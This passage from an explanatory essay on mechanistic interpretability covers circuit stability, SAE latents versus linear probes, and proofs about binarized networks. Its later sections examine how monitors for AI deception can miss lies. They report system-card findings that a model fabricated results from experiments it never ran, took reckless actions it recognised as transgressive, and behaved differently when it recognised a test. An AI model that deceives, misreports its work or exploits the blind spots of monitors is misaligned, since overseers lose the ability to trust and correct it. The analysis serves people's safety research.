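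Parekh then kept only the connections that appeared in all nine circuits, about a fortieth of those that appeared in any. To test this core, Parekh copied its activations from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for every node in any of the circuits. The core therefore matters, but the nodes it leaves out also have a substantial effect.

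Circuits also change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the average effect. When they resampled the prompts, the average overlap between circuits was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share about 72% of their connections.

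Changing the method had larger effects. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues used two methods and got circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with an overlap of 0.086, equivalent to three shared connections. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so neither was clearly better on this test. Circuits of those sizes can't overlap by more than 0.36, so some of the difference comes from where each method made its cut rather than from how it ranked the connections.

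Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an average overlap of 0.80. But when Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each sentence separately in GPT-2 small, they found that the sentence templates for one grammar task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. The results may differ because averaging scores over a mixture of templates would hide such a split. Weight-sparse networks didn't fix the problem, because with fewer nonzero weights, circuits overlapped more across different tasks as well as across templates.

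In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores. They then defined a task's circuit as the units kept in at least half of its examples.

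| Unit | Median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole neuron blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks but seldom recur across examples. Large components recur more often, but the circuits they form are hardly task-specific. When Li and Subramani required a unit to appear in every example's circuit, the remaining large components still covered 38.5% of an example's circuit on average, but almost no neurons remained. The scoring method affected the circuits at least as much as the task did. Among large components, the circuits found by EAP-IG and another method, RelP, overlapped by only 0.23 on the same task, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks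 overlapped by 0.56 on average.

The choice of unit also affects how large a circuit appears. Many researchers moved from neurons to SAE latents partly because neuron circuits seemed too big. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier comparisons had used the outputs of neuron blocks rather than the activations of the neurons inside them. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Scoring with RelP then closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. The test sentences were short and built from templates, so the result is compatible with neurons seldom recurring across Li and Subramani's tasks.

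Wilam's units are also block outputs. Arora and colleagues think neuron activations work better because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Using block outputs may be less of a problem in the weight-sparse model, which applies its own cut to them as well.

### Many exact answers in one small network

Even with more data and better scores, more than one circuit may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate by separating its outputs into 0s and 1s, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

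One neuron can have several readings, depending on the threshold used to binarize it. Suppose a neuron counts how many of its two binary inputs are 1, so it outputs 0, 1, or 2. A threshold of 0.5 makes it an OR, and a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND. Both correctly describe the binarized neuron, but neither describes the counting done by the original. Three neurons with two possible readings each could give up to eight explanations of the same circuit.

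Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has little effect, so the count could exaggerate how different they are. But the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

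### What to vary before believing a circuit

The cut takes the least compute to vary. Parekh's procedure added 0.19 seconds to the time needed to compute the scores, so researchers could easily report the share of reasonable cuts that each connection survives. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Learned masks need the same check with different random seeds. Researchers should report results for each prompt template separately, because an average across templates may not describe any of them. They should also try a second scoring method, type of ablation and unit, and report whether the circuit appears under only one combination.

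Another useful check is whether the method can fail. If pruning can find 30 nodes that solve a nonsense task, then finding a 30-node circuit for a real task is weak evidence of how the network does that task. If removing another task's circuit hurts performance on the real task as much as removing its own circuit, the circuit isn't specific to that task.

Even a circuit that passes all these checks may be wrong, since a unit that is always on is perfectly stable. A harder test is whether the circuit predicts how the full network behaves on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. The bracket-counting circuit passed such a test by correctly predicting errors on long lists, but many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed one.

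## How far can a safety argument rely on discretized findings?

We have some reason to trust the bracket-counting circuit because it predicted what a network would do. Safety arguments, however, often depend on a claim that a network doesn't do something, such as deceive its users. One could try to support such a claim by finding an SAE latent for deception and checking that it stays off.

### From a silent latent to a claim of absence

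The inference has four steps, and each of them involves a cut.

1. A language model reads texts on which the latent fires strongly and labels it "deception". The label depends on where "strong" begins, and it may not fit weaker activations.
2. A monitor records the latent as on if its value exceeds a threshold. A transcript has many tokens, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the highest value.
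3. The researcher takes "off" to mean that the transcript contains no deception. That requires the latent to fire on nearly every kind of deception, but a tight limit on active latents can cause feature absorption, as it did with the letter latents in Gemma.
4. The researcher concludes that the model doesn't deceive. This depends on which transcripts the monitor covered, and on how few firings count as none.

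Errors in these steps weaken a claim that deception is absent much more than a claim that it is present. Suppose the latent fires on 95% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. Firing then multiplies the odds of deception by 95, and not firing divides them by about 20. If the latent actually fires on only 10% of deceptive transcripts, firing still multiplies the odds by 10, but not firing divides them by just 1.1. A researcher can also read a transcript on which the latent fired to see whether the model lied, but has no similar way to narrow the search for deception the latent missed.

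*The Secret Agenda* (2025) found latents that failed in this way. The researchers had language models play a hidden-role game in which the models plainly lied, and looked at automatically labelled latents from GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. Some of these labels describe texts about deception, which probably have little in common with a model telling a lie. The secrecy latent might make a usable detector, but the researchers needed known examples of lies to learn that.

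### A monitor for a rare event

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, and we run a monitor on a million transcripts. The monitor has 95% recall (the share of true cases it catches) and a 1% false alarm rate. It catches 95 of the 100 deceptive transcripts, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

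Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. The table is based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for honest transcripts and 3.97 for deceptive ones. These values give 95% recall at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall | Cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
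| 1.28 | 10% | 99.6% | 0.4 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 81% | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 60% | 40 | 100 | 37% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 38% | 62 | 10 | 79% |

No row suits every purpose. Someone who wants to investigate alarms by hand might choose the threshold in the fourth row, but it misses 40 of the 100 cases, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence of honesty.

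A second check helps more than moving the threshold. If another monitor with the same error rates reviews the 10,094 alarms, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms remain. Nearly half of the remaining alarms are then real, and overall recall is still 90%.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Both stages used text rather than latents, but the incidents would be just as rare for a monitor built on latents.

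The four incidents were already known. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three and missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, which no choice of threshold would have fixed. Catching all four known cases is also weak evidence about recall, since a search with only 47% recall would do so about 5% of the time. To rule out recall below 95% with the same confidence, a researcher would need to plant 59 independent cases and catch them all, and the result would apply only to cases like the planted ones.

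### What developers read before a release

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe several uses of evidence from inside the models. The most recent cards rely less on SAE latents and more on written descriptions of activations.

| Model | Internal evidence | Kind of reading | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Representations of being tested | Intervention: researchers inhibited them | Behavioural audits, monitoring of pilot use, outside testing |
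| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | SAE latents, attribution graphs, activation oracles | Estimated effects, in the graphs | Tests for reward hacking, sabotage and evaluation awareness |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | SAE latents and representations of being tested | Estimated effects, and interventions | A broad alignment assessment and capability tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Written descriptions of activations | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Behavioural audits, monitoring, checks for deliberate underperformance |
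| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Readouts from interpretability tools | Scores from 1 to 10, cut at 6 | Behavioural audits |

The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, were the outside testers in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Anthropic describes its interpretability methods for Opus 4.6 as practical tools for investigating behaviour. An attribution graph estimates how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

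Anthropic continued this work with Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that system card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The researchers used gradients to find latents that affected the output, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". This selection depends on the size of a latent's effect, so it requires more than knowing whether the latent is on or off. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* adds that Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the activations, even when the model's output didn't mention being tested, and then suppressed them.

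Suppressing a representation tests whether behaviour depends on it. If a model behaves worse once it no longer seems to recognise a test, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, concluding that the behaviour didn't depend on recognition is another claim of absence, and the researcher has to show that the intervention removed the recognition and didn't just weaken one of several latents that carry it.

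Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless actions for a user while its internals indicated that it knew they were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 contains a similar finding. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won "decisively" in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. A natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description, described the model as inventing an experiment it had never run. A reader can confirm from the transcript alone that the runs never happened, and the autoencoder's description adds evidence that the model knew this.

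A Claude-based investigator used this autoencoder on transcripts, most of which behavioural monitoring had already flagged. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. This method is sensible for explaining suspicious behaviour, but it can't show that unflagged transcripts are free of problems. The activations also came from an early version of the model. The behavioural audit was broader, with about 4,100 simulated investigations, and Anthropic separately checked 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance.

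An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript for Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The yes-or-no cutoff was a score of 6, which 43% of transcripts met or exceeded, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Scores from 2 to 5 meant weak evidence, or awareness that wasn't connected to anything the model did, so a score below the cutoff doesn't show that the model took the other 57% for real use. cheema also objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which readers need to decide how much to trust the audit.

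None of these uses treats a silent latent as proof of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does argue that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training the models actually received, and the alignment assessment, of which internal readings are only one part. The report separately claims that safeguards would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm if such misalignment did exist.

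Several kinds of evidence are better than one if they don't all fail on the same cases. Three checks that each miss 20% of cases will together miss only 0.8% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same cases. A model that recognises when it is being tested could weaken several checks at once. One limitation Anthropic lists for the argument is that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

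### Latents against plain linear probes

When a researcher knows what to look for and has labelled examples, the obvious alternative to a latent is a linear probe, which classifies using a weighted sum of the activations themselves. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request, but the test set used different ones. The test set also had prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

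The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which needs no threshold. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 latents could, and did nearly as well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but transferred less well to the new ones. Further training the SAE on chat data closed about half of the gap.

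The latents kept their activation strengths in this comparison, so binarization can't explain the result. Some of the loss came from the SAE. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.039 to 0.048 on new prompts but only by about 0.002 on familiar ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

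Those small losses in AUROC can mean a large drop in recall at a fixed false alarm rate. Under the normal model used for the monitoring table, an AUROC of 0.999 gives 98% recall at a 1% false alarm rate, while an AUROC of 0.96 gives only 56%. Even a near-perfect AUROC doesn't solve the problem of rare events, since the monitor in the rare-event example would have an AUROC of 0.998.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why the latents did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. They gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar results, but they did find SAEs useful for checking data. One of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and it worked well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They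 cleaned the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. Other researchers have found such flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scores highest.

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong kind of task, because a researcher detecting harmful intent already knows which concept to look for. They argue that SAEs are better at producing concepts nobody thought to ask about, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many people click on it. They don't dispute the negative results, and point out that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from.

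This is a good argument for using SAEs in audits, where the worst problems may be ones that nobody has named. But an SAE can miss concepts that the network represents, so failing to find a problem with one still doesn't show that the problem is absent.

Later results on detection are broadly similar to earlier ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with ordinary activations for detecting several kinds of lie in Gemma-2-27B, using only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The latents did about as well as the activations or slightly worse on most datasets, but they improved some probes in a setting where lies overlapped with signals about harmful content.

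### What a proof about zeros and ones covers

The best case for using discrete descriptions in a safety argument is that a computer can check a logical rule on every possible input. No amount of testing gives the same assurance for a network with real-valued inputs. A rule with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 input combinations, few enough to check quickly. With a few hundred inputs, checking every combination is impossible, although a logic solver can sometimes prove a property without listing them all.

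In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) build networks that are Boolean from the start. The first layer selects input bits or their opposites. Each later node selects two outputs from the previous layer and applies one of 16 logic gates, one for each way to assign a 0 or 1 to the four combinations of two bits. Training adjusts the probability of each selection, and drawing one selection for every node gives an ordinary logic circuit.

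They prove that every draw is a valid circuit, regardless of training. They also prove that, for any Boolean function, the probabilities can be set so that the chance of drawing a circuit that computes it is as close to 1 as desired. The number of nodes needed stays manageable if the function depends on few of its inputs, growing no faster than *B* log *B* when it depends on at most log *B* of *B* inputs.

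In tests on small logical formulas, the circuits got every row of the truth table right for 97.1% of formulas, and ordinary ReLU networks did so for 98.7% to 99.9%, depending on their size. However, only about 10% of the units in the ReLU networks' first hidden layer, and about 20% across all hidden layers, took at most two values over all the inputs. Li and colleagues say this casts doubt on those networks' ability to reason. That seems too strong, since the networks got more formulas right, and a unit with three values, such as a counter, can still be part of a correct calculation. Still, most of the networks' units have no exact on-or-off description.

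The Boolean networks are guaranteed to be logic circuits, but not to compute the right function, and in about 3% of tests they computed the wrong one. An exhaustive check would catch those errors, provided someone can write down the right answer for every input. Writing down those answers is easy for a logical formula but hard for a requirement like "does not deceive the user".

For a network that wasn't built this way, a researcher can only prove things about a binarized copy. Suppose the original gives a danger score N(x) on input *x*, the copy gives B(x), and the score must never exceed *c*. If

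|N(x) − B(x)| ≤ ε for every permitted *x*,

then proving that B(x) ≤ c − ε for every such *x* also proves that N(x) ≤ c. Without a known ε, the proof about the copy leaves the original free to do anything.

Useful values of ε are hard to get. Suppose the score adds up the activations of 1,000 neurons, each with a weight of 0.1, and binarizing changes each activation by at most 0.5. If all the errors are that large and have the same sign, the score changes by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the typical change would be only about 0.9. The proof has to use the worst case of 50, which may be larger than any score the network produces. In a network with several layers, later layers can also enlarge the errors from earlier ones.

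Testing how often the discretized copy agrees with the original model can't rule out rare disagreements. If the two agree on all of 10,000 random inputs, the rate of disagreement is probably below 0.03%, but that still allows up to about 300 disagreements in a million requests. The estimate also holds only if future inputs resemble the tested ones, and someone trying to misuse the model will look for inputs unlike them.

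A developer could avoid the gap by deploying the Boolean rule itself, such as one that blocks a message if the deception latent is on and the message goes outside the company. A computer can check that rule in all four cases, but not whether the latent turns on when the model is lying.
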